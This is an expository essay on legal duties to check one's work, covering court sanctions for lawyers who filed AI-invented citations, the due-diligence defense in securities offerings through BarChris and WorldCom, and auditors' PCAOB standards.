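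In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit referred a lawyer to its grievance panel after she relied on a nonexistent case generated by AI. The committee that drafted Rule 11 had avoided prescribing any steps for lawyers' inquiries, but the court held that the rule requires lawyers, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. Judge Failla later applied this passage in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

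### No account of any checking

In *Fletcher*, a trial judge ordered the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for filing a lawsuit without even a minimal investigation of the client's claims. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, signed the reply brief in the appeal. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, canceled the order in January 2026, partly because Jaffer deserved a better chance to defend his investigation. But the court had also found 21 serious errors in Hersh's brief.

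Sixteen of them were fabricated quotations. Hersh attributed two to *Cooter & Gell*, the case about the menswear stores, including a warning against using sanctions as "mere fee-shifting devices." The other five were misstatements of law or fact. For example, she wrote that one decision had reversed a sanctions award when the court had affirmed it, and that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion when the lender had served one.

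The judges asked Hersh whether and how she had verified her brief. She said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases." When they asked which ones, she named six services. The judges looked through the case summaries on three of them and found none of the quotations. A fourth, Google Scholar, has no such summaries, and the other two were generative AI products. Hersh now admitted to using AI, but only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She still did not explain how she had verified her factual assertions, so the court concluded that she "took none" of the necessary steps.

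That inference places much of the practical burden of proof on the person who signed. It was fair here because Hersh knew what she had done, the court had asked her directly, and opening the cited cases would have exposed most of the errors. If she had checked, she could have described how. Her silence would prove less if nobody had asked, or if a careful reader might have missed the errors.

The court ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming. Rule 11 governs trial courts, so the judges relied on an appellate rule about lawyers' conduct and on their inherent power to control their own proceedings.

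The Seventh Circuit was gentler in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026. According to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer said they came from another brief that could no longer be found. The court only admonished the lawyer, because the errors were unintentional, the lawyer was contrite and the fake cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. It also criticized opposing counsel, though less strongly, for missing the fake cases.

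### A real case with the wrong contents

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, the lawyers refused to explain themselves. Van Irion had filed several lawsuits for Glenn Whiting over a fireworks show in Athens, and Russ Egli joined him on appeal. In an opinion by Judge Bush (2026), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs for three appeals, not counting typos or possible carelessness.

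One citation was to a 2022 Sixth Circuit decision called *Jones v. Hamilton County*. The volume and page numbers lead to a different appeals court's decisions on unfair competition and a guilty plea. There is a real *Jones v. Hamilton County* from 2023, and it supports one of the points the lawyers cited *Jones* for. But they also claimed that *Jones* exempts people without lawyers from a certain kind of sanction, and the court in the real case upheld that kind of sanction. A search for the name would have found the real decision, but the lawyers would have had to read it to discover this mistake.

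The Sixth Circuit ordered Irion and Egli to:

- supply copies of every authority they had cited, with the quoted passages highlighted;
- say who had written the briefs and whether they had used AI;
- explain how they had checked the citations.

The two lawyers answered that the order was void because a judge had not signed it, and accused the court of harassment. The judges also rejected a claim of confidentiality. They held that disclosing whether and how a lawyer checks citations reveals neither legal advice nor her notes and drafts. That makes this part of her inquiry easier to examine than her conversations with a client.

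Irion and Egli never answered, so the court did not establish whether they had used AI (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, 2026), but the result did not depend on whether they had. Bush adopted a California court's statement that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the lawyer has not personally "read and verified."

Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they had to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. An appeals court can award fees and costs for a frivolous appeal even if the fault was inadvertent, but the $15,000 fines relied on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith. The judges found an improper motive partly because the lawyers had used invented law to seek a result that real law did not allow. That reason is weak by itself, since someone who innocently trusts a chatbot does the same thing, and the lawyers' refusal to explain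 is better evidence of bad faith.

### Three rounds of AI review

In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, the lawyer Steven Feldman described an elaborate checking process. He represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the judge to dismiss the claims against it. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the problem and emailed him the details. Feldman responded by asking MacMull to check the replacement brief.

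Judge Failla questioned Feldman under oath. He testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used the citation checker Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again." He suspected that these reviews had introduced the false citations. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases. She added that even if his account were true, he had violated Rule 11 by submitting the cases without reading them.

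Feldman may have felt that each review was another check, but none required him to look at a court decision. A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, the lawyer asked Claude, an AI chatbot, to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

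Chatbots can write convincing citations to invented cases, and a second chatbot may accept one because it looks right. Software that looks up each citation in a collection of real decisions is a better check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project builds for this purpose.

A tool that only confirms that a case exists would miss many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases accounted for 53% of them, misrepresentations of real cases for 26%, and false quotations for 20%. A lawyer would have to read the opinion to catch most of the misrepresentations and false quotations.

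Feldman also said he had no time to visit the bar association's library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main paid legal databases. Lack of time can excuse a less thorough investigation of facts, but Failla did not accept it as an excuse for the citations. In her view, Feldman should not have cited a case he could not verify. This strictness is reasonable because a lawyer can nearly always leave out a case she hasn't read. If her argument then has no support, she needs to know that before filing.

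### Conscious avoidance as bad faith

Failla had raised the question of sanctions herself, so she could not punish Feldman for carelessness alone. Judges in the Second Circuit must find subjective bad faith when they act without a motion. The requirement comes from *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), in which the appeals court voted two to one to reverse a trial judge's sanction of lawyers who had let their client submit a false affidavit. The majority noted that lawyers have no safe harbor when a judge acts without a motion, and worried that an objective test might deter them from submitting evidence that they should submit.

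Rodriguez reports that most federal appeals courts apply the ordinary objective standard in these cases. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits look for conduct close to contempt of court. Only the Second Circuit has expressly required subjective bad faith.

The effect of the requirement is clearest in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen gave his lawyer, David Schwartz, three fake cases. Schwartz filed them unchecked because he assumed that another lawyer, whose skill he respected, had found them. The judge called this "extreme carelessness" at most and imposed no sanction. Schwartz was in much the same position as Moore, the tramway director in *Derry v Peek* who trusted the company's solicitors.

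Conscious avoidance, another name for willful blindness, lets a judge find bad faith without proof that the lawyer knew his citations were false. Judge Failla found that Feldman knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations. He avoided confirming this by refusing to read the cases.

This reasoning concerns the method rather than any particular citation. Feldman could have thought each case more likely real than not, and 46 of the 60 did exist. But suppose he thought each citation had a one in 20 chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 were real would then be less than 5%. He could therefore have been almost certain that the brief contained a fake case without suspecting any particular one.

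A lawyer who sincerely thinks AI review will remove the fakes does not believe this, so the finding is most open to question for the first brief. It is much stronger for the later filings. In his response to Failla's order, Feldman attributed to *Mata* a sentence that does not appear in it, and that Failla traced to an article about the case. After she warned him again, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

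Under *Mata*, it is also bad faith for a lawyer to claim knowledge he knows he lacks. This resembles the clause about basis in section 526 of the Restatement. If a lawyer knows that his signature certifies a reasonable inquiry and that he has made none, he is knowingly making a false claim about his own checking, even if he trusts the cases. On that view, *Cohen* looks too lenient, unless Schwartz thought that relying on a respected colleague counted as a reasonable inquiry.

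Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defense. She explained that she had considered lesser sanctions, but that Feldman had kept filing false citations despite repeated warnings. She also noted that a client is bound by its lawyer's actions. The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, chose not to sanction Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part in the misconduct. Failla did not find that Affable had taken part either, and a penalty on Feldman alone would have fallen on the lawyer who could have read the cases.

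On October 9, 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review (2026). She cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practiced alone and had limited means. Feldman argued that MacMull's investigation had been unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on opposing lawyers to report false citations.

### Counting the cases

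Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these decisions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI software, reports that on October 10, 2026, the list contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Legal Reader reports 526 American cases for all of 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions included as judgment calls. The list therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that a lawyer quietly corrected. It also relies on people sending in cases.

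For these reasons, the total cannot show how often AI invents citations or what share of filings contain invented ones. More people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for its mistakes, so the count could rise even if AI-assisted briefs became more accurate. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

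Most of the cases on the list involve people representing themselves, so the total doesn't measure misconduct by lawyers. The Fifth Circuit counted 239 American cases involving lawyers when it consulted the list in February 2026. The list does show that some lawyers still filed citations they hadn't read after the publicity around *Mata*.

### Whether to change the rules

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that generative AI was not used to prepare a document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. It received thirteen comments, many objecting that existing rules already require accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that "the rules we have are well equipped" for these cases, though she thought the problem was getting worse.

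Her two statements are compatible, because a rule can give judges ample power to punish lawyers without changing how lawyers behave. The abandoned certificate might have helped with both punishment and behavior. A lawyer about to sign a statement that a human has checked the text has to think about whether anyone did. If nobody did and he signs anyway, he tells a specific lie, which is direct evidence for a judge who must find bad faith. The best argument against the certificate is that it covers AI-generated text rather than all cited authorities. The lawyer in *Dec* said the fake cases came from someone else's brief, and a certificate about AI would not have made anyone check them. A certificate that a human had opened every cited authority would avoid that problem.

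Rodriguez, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that present sanctions do not deter lawyers who save time and money by skipping the checks. In the Rule 11 cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Opponents' costs could be far higher. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida judge ordered a lawyer who had misused AI across four related cases to pay $85,567.75 in fees and costs. Rodriguez proposes four changes to Rule 11:

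1. Clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires.
2. Reject the bad-faith standard for sanctions that judges impose without a motion.
3. Remove the 21-day safe harbor for hallucinated material.
4. Give judges more freedom to compensate the people harmed.

The second and fourth proposals are the most persuasive. The second would hold lawyers in New York to the standard that already applies in most of the country, and *Cohen* shows the kind of conduct that the current difference can excuse. The fourth would help people like MacMull, whose work costs more than a typical fine. The first would add little for citations, because *Park* already requires lawyers to read them.

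Removing the safe harbor could be a mistake, since an opponent can usually spot an invented case easily. Without that protection, a lawyer who discovers the error may keep quiet and hope nobody checks.

In *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry*, a *UC Law Journal* article, Greaves (2026) argues that the usual ways of deciding whether to trust a new technology do not work for AI, and that AI mistakes disrupt the usual ways of assigning blame. Nobody can look inside a generative model afterward to retrace its reasoning, and lawyers have not agreed on what "reasonable" means for AI. She concludes that Rule 11 needs amending.

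Her objection has little force for citations. A lawyer can open *Jones v. Hamilton County* and see that it does not support her without knowing how a model produced the citation. The court can blame her for not checking, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. "Just do your job and read the cases," Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told the news agency AFP.

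Greaves's argument is stronger where no single document can settle whether the output is right. A lawyer who asks AI to summarize thousands of contracts gains little if she has to read them all to check the summaries. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an ethics opinion from 2024, allows for this by making the amount of review required depend on the tool and the task. If she has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not need to read every contract.

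## The due-diligence defense in securities offerings

The documents for a large public sale of securities contain more facts than any one person can check. They describe a whole company, including its debts, customers and plans. Managers, directors, lawyers, accountants and bankers all work on them. American law makes the company and many of these people liable if the documents are false, but anyone except the company can avoid liability by proving that they checked what they reasonably should have.

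### Who answers for a false registration statement

A company that wants to sell new securities to the American public must generally file a registration statement, including the prospectus that investors receive, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) lets a buyer sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture.

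The buyer can sue:

- everyone who signed the statement, which includes the company and its senior officers;
- every director, and anyone who agreed to appear in the statement as a future director;
- accountants, engineers and other experts, but only for the parts they agreed to certify;
- every underwriter, usually an investment bank that buys the securities from the company and resells them.

The buyer does not have to prove that any defendant was dishonest or careless. He usually does not have to show that he relied on the statement either, but he loses if the defendants prove that he knew it was false.

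The company that issues the securities has no due-diligence defense, because Section 11 offers its defenses only to people "other than the issuer." Even if the company checked everything, it must compensate investors for a material error. There is a good case for this rule, since the company keeps the records and received the investors' money, perhaps at a price that the error inflated. Damages also cannot exceed the offering price, so paying them is somewhat like giving a refund.

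Everyone else must prove that they met the required standard. Under *Hedley Byrne*, by contrast, the person who relied on a statement must prove that the speaker was careless. Reversing the burden makes sense here because an investor cannot know what a bank asked the company in private, while the bank can keep a record. Congress also thought that underwriters were unusually well placed to discover the facts and insist on disclosure, and that the threat of liability would make them investigate. But it refused to make them insurers, so a bank that investigates properly and still misses a fraud owes nothing under Section 11.

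### Two tests for one document

The standard depends on whether an expert has vouched for the part that turns out to be false. Courts often call the first test below the due-diligence defense and the second the reliance defense, though lawyers also use "due diligence" for both.

| | Parts no expert vouches for | Parts certified by another expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | Description of the business, use of the money, unaudited quarterly figures | Audited annual accounts |
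| Investigation | Reasonable investigation | None, unless there is reason to doubt the expert |
| Grounds | Reasonable ground to believe the part was true | No reasonable ground to believe it was untrue |
| Belief | Actually believed it was true | Did not believe it was untrue |

An expert has to meet the first test for the part he certifies himself.

Section 11, unlike Britain's Directors Liability Act 1890, expressly requires a reasonable investigation, so a director can't defend an uncertified statement just by showing that he had good grounds for it.

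The two tests also differ for a person with no opinion. A director who never thinks about the audited accounts doesn't believe they are untrue, so he can pass the second test if he had no reason to doubt them. He would fail the first test even if he had investigated, because it requires him to believe the statement is true.

Under both tests, reasonableness means what the law would require of "a prudent man in the management of his own property." A judge can therefore find that a whole profession checks too little, which is harder when ordinary practice sets the standard, as it did for bankers' references in *Hedley Byrne*. But a prudent man also weighs the cost of checking against the amount at stake, and he would check far less before buying one bond than before buying a whole issue. The comparison makes most sense for an underwriter if we imagine him investing his own money in everything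 he sells.

The SEC introduced Rule 176 in 1981 to list circumstances that bear on what is reasonable. They include:

- the type of company, security and defendant;
- an officer's position, and any other connection a director has with the company;
- whether the defendant reasonably relied on people whose jobs should have given them the facts;
- an underwriter's role and the information available to him;
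- whether the defendant was responsible for an earlier document when the company first filed it, if the registration statement incorporates that document.

The rule does not specify how much weight each circumstance deserves. Some underwriters wanted automatic protection for statements that a company incorporated from its earlier reports, but the SEC refused.

### BarChris, defendant by defendant

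BarChris built bowling alleys during a boom in the sport. Its sales rose from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960, but customers paid most of the price in installments after construction, so it was constantly short of cash. In May 1961 it raised about $3.3 million by selling debentures, a type of corporate bond. By then the industry was building too many alleys, and BarChris filed for bankruptcy in October 1962. Buyers of the debentures sued under Section 11. *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (McLean, 1968) gave the first detailed account of how much checking the defenses require.

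BarChris owed three of its officers $386,615, although its prospectus implied that it owed its officers nothing. The three were holding repayment checks that they had agreed not to deposit until the debenture money arrived. The prospectus also said that about $1.7 million would go toward expanding construction, but the officers intended to spend more than $1 million of it on existing bills and debts.

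McLean found that a third passage, though literally true, gave the misleading impression that BarChris's customers were paying reliably. BarChris sold its customers' promissory notes to finance companies, and the prospectus stated that it had been required to buy back less than half of 1% of them. But four customers were so far behind that one finance company, Talcott, could have demanded that BarChris buy back more than $1.35 million of notes. Talcott had not quite made that demand when the registration statement took effect.

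The officers had the weakest defenses. Russo, the executive vice president, had lent BarChris money and negotiated with Talcott, so he could not have believed that the prospectus was accurate. The two founders, Vitolo and Pugliese, were also holding checks. Neither had any training in finance, and Pugliese had left school in seventh grade. The judge held that a director who signs the document is liable whether or not he reads or understands it. This rule is hard on a builder with little schooling, but he could have asked someone to explain the document before he signed.

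Kircher, the treasurer, was a certified public accountant. He said that he had never worked on a registration statement before and had relied on the lawyers and auditors, who could find the facts in the company's books. But Kircher himself had told Russo and Vitolo to hold some of their checks. Because he knew facts that contradicted the registration statement, other people's failure to find them did not excuse him. He also lost the reliance defense for the audited figures, since he had reason to think that some of them were wrong.

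Two junior officers, the controller Trilling and a young staff lawyer named Birnbaum, may have been unaware of many of the errors. Birnbaum could rely on the audited figures, but Trilling could not, because he knew of some of the problems and did not prove that he had no reasonable ground to doubt those figures. Both were liable for the uncertified parts because they had left the checking to others.

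Auslander, an outside director, had joined the board a month before the registration statement took effect. He signed amendments without reading them because the officers assured him everything was correct. The judge accepted his reliance on the auditors for the figures they had certified but held him liable for the other parts, reasoning that a prudent man would not act on an important matter knowing none of the facts and trusting people he had only just met.

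Auslander could have asked for time to read the document, so the outcome is less severe than it may seem for someone so new. Section 11 also protects a director who resigns before the statement takes effect and tells the company and the SEC in writing that he won't be responsible for it.

Grant was both a director of BarChris and a partner in its outside law firm. He drafted the registration statement, using the company's earlier ones as a model. The investors sued him as a director, not for bad legal work, but his role as a lawyer affected how much the judge expected of him. Grant honestly believed the company's officers, who had misled him, but he still lost because he had not checked matters he could easily have verified from contracts and other company records. He didn't have to audit the company. But he wrote that customers were paying reliably, and he could have checked this by asking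 to see letters from the finance company, Talcott, which listed the arrears.

The underwriters had done more work than most of the other defendants. Lead underwriter Drexel or its lawyers read earlier prospectuses, annual reports, five years of minutes and major contracts, and compared BarChris with its competitors. They also attended several meetings, asked pertinent questions and revised successive drafts. But when BarChris's managers gave satisfactory answers, Drexel and its lawyers made "almost no attempt to verify" them. The due-diligence defense failed for all eight underwriters on the uncertified parts of the registration statement, including the seven that had left the investigation to Drexel.

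The judge reasoned that investors gain nothing from holding underwriters responsible if underwriters can just repeat what a company tells them. Even asking good questions may not be enough, because the company can answer with a more convincing lie. If Drexel had asked Russo whether BarChris had repaid its officers, he could have shown it the company's checks, and only the bank records would have revealed that nobody had deposited most of them.

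The auditors, Peat, Marwick, were liable as experts for the figures they had certified. Berardi, their senior accountant on the job, had to decide how much income to count from alleys that BarChris had not finished by the end of 1960. He tested the company's estimates against its profits on eleven completed jobs, which McLean considered reasonable. But Berardi then treated two unfinished alleys as complete when, on the best evidence, they were 78% and 82% complete. This overstated sales by $148,900.

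Before the offering, Berardi also reviewed whether later events had made the certified figures misleading. His firm had given him a suitable written program, but he did not complete some of the steps and accepted officers' answers without verifying them. The judge held him to a standard no higher than the accounting profession's own. Berardi did not meet it, so the firm lost its defense.

### The WorldCom bond offerings

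By 2000, underwriters had much less time to investigate. The SEC had allowed large companies to register securities in advance and sell them later in batches, a practice called shelf registration. These companies could also incorporate reports they had already filed instead of repeating the information.

WorldCom, one of these companies, was the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States. Its biggest expense was line costs, which included what it paid other companies to carry its traffic. In April 2001 its managers began recording some of these costs as investments in equipment, starting with $771 million for one quarter. The company collapsed in 2002. When it corrected its accounts for 2000 and 2001, about $50 billion of net worth became a deficit of about $20 billion.

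WorldCom sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion a year later, then the largest public debt offering in American history. The lead banks were Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, and J.P. Morgan. Citigroup agreed in May 2004 to pay investors $2.575 billion, according to *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page from BLB&G, a law firm that represented them. The other banks asked the trial judge to rule in their favor without a trial. Cote (2004) mostly refused in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, so her opinion explains only what a jury could have found.

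The only written record of the banks' investigation for the 2000 offering was a memorandum by their lawyers describing a telephone call with Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, and a review of minutes, public filings, press releases and documents about a planned merger. In 2001 the banks sent WorldCom written questions, reviewed similar documents and took part in three calls, one of them with WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Sullivan, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, assured them he had nothing else material to disclose. In its own guide, J.P. Morgan warned its bankers not to take a company's statements "at face value."

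#### The ratio that looked too good

The banks argued that they could rely on Andersen's audits of WorldCom's annual accounts. The investors replied that WorldCom's low line costs were a red flag that should have led the banks to question those accounts. WorldCom reported that line costs took up 43% of its revenue in 1999 and 39.6% in 2000. By the investors' calculations, these percentages were significantly lower than those of AT&T and Sprint, its closest competitors. Since all three sold similar services in a fiercely competitive market, the investors thought a careful bank would have asked how WorldCom kept its costs so much lower relative to revenue.

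The banks argued that the ratio couldn't be a red flag because anyone could have made the comparison from public information, nobody had announced that it suggested fraud, and the figure was part of the audited accounts. They thought only "clear and direct" notice of an accounting problem should count.

Cote rejected each point. Underwriters are supposed to apply their own expertise to public information, so other people's failure to notice something does not excuse them. The investors had also compared the audited figure with facts from outside WorldCom, and that comparison could reveal a problem the audit had missed. She held that anything that gives a prudent person reason to doubt the statement can be a red flag, even if it does not look like an accounting problem. She left a jury to decide whether the difference was large enough to be a red flag and whether the investors had calculated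 it correctly.

She did reject one alleged warning sign. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his shares and faced ruin if their price fell. The banks knew this, but they had no evidence that he was untrustworthy. His debts gave him a motive to inflate the accounts, but they didn't indicate that any particular figure was wrong. This distinction is sensible, though a banker who noticed both the debts and the ratio would have more reason to ask about the ratio.

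An underwriter can keep the reliance defense if it follows up a red flag properly. In *Software Toolworks*, underwriters found a memorandum showing that a company had backdated a sales contract to record the income earlier. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts and checked the accounting method with other accounting firms. The appeals court held that this was enough, but added that the underwriters could not have relied on the audit if they had found the memorandum and done nothing.

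#### Why comfort letters were not enough

The registration statements also included quarterly accounts, which Andersen had reviewed but not audited. A review does not involve testing the company's records or finding independent support for its managers' answers. Andersen reported on its reviews in comfort letters to the banks. In the 2000 letter, Andersen stated that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the figures needed material changes.

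The banks wanted the same protection for these figures as for audited ones. Cote explained that an accountant's opinion counts as expert certification under Section 11 only if:

1. it appears in the registration statement;
2. it is an audit opinion;
3. the accountant has consented to its inclusion.

A comfort letter fails at least the second condition. An SEC rule also excludes reviews of quarterly accounts from the parts that an accountant certifies. The SEC adopted this exclusion in 1979 to encourage auditors to do such reviews without fear of Section 11 liability. If underwriters could treat a review as certification, neither they nor the auditors would have to prove they had investigated the figures.

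Cote regarded comfort letters as important evidence of a reasonable investigation, but not enough on their own. She also rejected the banks' warning that they would have to hire accountants to repeat every audit, because there are many ways to investigate that go beyond accepting a letter but fall short of auditing the company again.

The 2001 letters were themselves a reason to ask more questions, because they omitted the usual assurance that the quarterly figures followed generally accepted accounting principles. They gave only a weaker assurance, that WorldCom had prepared the figures in much the same way as its annual accounts. A banker at J.P. Morgan and one of the banks' lawyers noticed the change. A banker at Salomon Smith Barney thought it was important to understand the change, but advised against being "too vocal" because WorldCom was "a bear to deal with on that subject."

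#### The banks' own money

Several of the banks had examined WorldCom much more closely in their role as lenders. In February 2001, J.P. Morgan, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank lowered their internal ratings of its credit. WorldCom then told banks that they could underwrite the new bonds only if they also helped to renew its line of credit. J.P. Morgan agreed and, while helping to sell the bonds, bought contracts that would pay it if WorldCom defaulted. J.P. Morgan's lead investment banker on the offering testified that she had not known about the downgrade.

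A bank can lower a company's credit rating without suspecting false accounts, since a struggling company can report its losses honestly and banks often reduce their risks. But the statute's standard is how a prudent man would manage his own property, and there was evidence of how the banks managed theirs. A jury could have asked why their bankers didn't question Sullivan about the weaknesses that their own lending departments had found.

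The banks also argued that no reasonable investigation would have uncovered the fraud, because WorldCom's managers had hidden it from everyone outside the company. Cote held that this would not matter, because the defense depends on whether a bank investigated reasonably, regardless of what it found or would have found. She pointed out that if a bank never investigates, nobody can know what it would have found or what further disclosures it would have demanded.

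In 2002 a member of WorldCom's internal audit team followed up an unfamiliar phrase, "prepaid capacity," that a manager had used in a meeting. Using a new software tool, he traced the false entries in a few hours. He had access to the company's books, so his success doesn't prove that the banks would have found the fraud. The remaining banks settled before trial, so no jury decided whether their three telephone calls were enough for an $11.9 billion offering.

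### Opinions that imply an inquiry

Companies often write "we believe" in a registration statement. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a statement of belief can violate Section 11 even if the company sincerely holds that belief. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. In its registration statement, it said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with the law. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking illegal payments from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

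The Sixth Circuit ruled that the investors only had to allege that the opinion was wrong. Justice Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. A company that writes "we believe our contracts are lawful" makes a factual claim about its own belief. That claim is true if the company holds the belief, even if the contracts turn out to be illegal.

But Section 11 also covers omissions that make a statement misleading. Kagan reasoned that investors expect a company's opinion about its legal compliance to have a suitable basis. If Omnicare had formed its belief without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, it could mislead investors by leaving that out. The omitted fact must be material, concern what the company did or knew, and conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the whole document. A company can avoid the problem by explaining the basis for its opinion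 or making clear how tentative the opinion is.

The checking behind an issuer's opinion may therefore determine whether the opinion was misleading in the first place, even though checking is no defense for an issuer that misstates a fact.

Section 526 of the Restatement also covers a speaker who implies a basis he lacks, but only if he knows that he lacks it. Under *Omnicare*, liability depends instead on what a reasonable investor would infer. Justice Scalia, who joined only part of the Court's opinion, objected that a statement of opinion normally implies only that the speaker considers his grounds adequate. His reading suits a casual remark better than a registration statement, which investors read as a formal document that a company has prepared with care.

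The Court requires an investor who sues to do more than allege that the company lacked a reasonable basis. He must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge that it should have disclosed, and he may have trouble finding them before he can demand its records.

### Is the defense worth its cost?

Critics complain that modern offerings leave no time for the work the defense requires. The law firm Weil observed after the *WorldCom* ruling that a company can complete a shelf offering in days or even hours. A bank that insists on a longer investigation may lose the job to a less demanding competitor. An American Bar Association committee told the SEC in 2001 that underwriters could not meet the standard under these conditions.

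Scholars whom Cote quoted disagreed about the remedy. John Coffee doubted in 1997 that underwriters still acted as gatekeepers, meaning independent firms that keep bad securities off the market by refusing to support them. Donald Langevoort saw a strong practical case for holding underwriters liable only if they were reckless. Frank Partnoy also questioned the due-diligence role, but proposed modified strict liability. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide how much investigation was reasonable, but underwriters could no longer avoid liability by investigating well.

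The SEC answered that banks could begin earlier by studying companies likely to hire them, attending meetings with analysts and reviewing each quarterly report as it appeared. It also reminded them that nobody has to go ahead with an offering before finishing the investigation.

*WorldCom* supports the SEC on this point. J.P. Morgan and Salomon Smith Barney had been working on other WorldCom transactions for months before the 2001 offering, and J.P. Morgan had a current analysis of WorldCom's credit, so lack of time does not explain why the conversations with Sullivan were so brief. A smaller bank that joins an offering at the last moment, with no previous dealings with the company, has a stronger complaint about lack of time.

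The objection that the standard is vague is harder to answer. In *Feit v. Leasco* (1971), the judge wrote that underwriters must play "devil's advocate" with managers. He found that the underwriters had "just barely" done enough, though they had examined the company's audit, studied its records, questioned its main bank and gone through the registration statement line by line. In a 1990 California case, underwriters won without a trial after more than twenty meetings with managers and extensive questioning of suppliers, customers and distributors. These cases show that a bank should talk to people outside the company, but they don't establish how many people it should talk to.

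Courts have had few chances to be more precise, because defendants facing huge damages tend to settle. Cote found that neither the Supreme Court nor her own appeals court had explored the defenses in any significant way, more than seventy years after Congress created them. This leaves careful banks uncertain about what the law requires, and some may collect documents for a future lawsuit instead of asking awkward questions that might reveal fraud. Langevoort's recklessness standard would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also protect a bank that honestly believed a company's answers and never checked them, so the underwriters in *BarChris* would probably have won under it.

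Some companies now go public without hiring underwriters in the usual way. Slack, a software company, did so in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell straight to the public on an exchange. Registered and unregistered shares went on sale together. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a buyer can sue under Section 11 only if he can trace his shares to the registration statement he claims was false. Few buyers can do this when both kinds of share trade together. A direct listing can therefore leave investors with no underwriter to investigate the company and little prospect of suing anyone under Section 11.

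## What auditors must do before they sign an opinion

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside accounting firm then examines the records behind them and signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair. Lenders and investors rely on that opinion, and underwriters can usually rely on audited figures without investigating them again.

Auditors of American public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards. Under Rule 11 and Section 11, judges mostly decide afterwards whether an inquiry was good enough, but the PCAOB sets out much of the required work in advance and sends inspectors to check whether auditors did it.

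### What an opinion asserts

In the usual favorable opinion, called an unqualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects." A company that earns $100 million a year can leave a $2,000 laptop out of its accounts and still receive this opinion, but it can't leave out a $40 million debt.

The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires an auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors usually test only some of a company's transactions and many figures are estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. Managers who commit fraud may also forge documents and agree on a false story.

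The auditor also states in her report that she followed the PCAOB's standards, and that statement can be false even if the accounts are right. Under AS 1000, she should give an unqualified opinion only if she followed those standards and has enough evidence to support the opinion.

### Pretended knowledge in Ultramares

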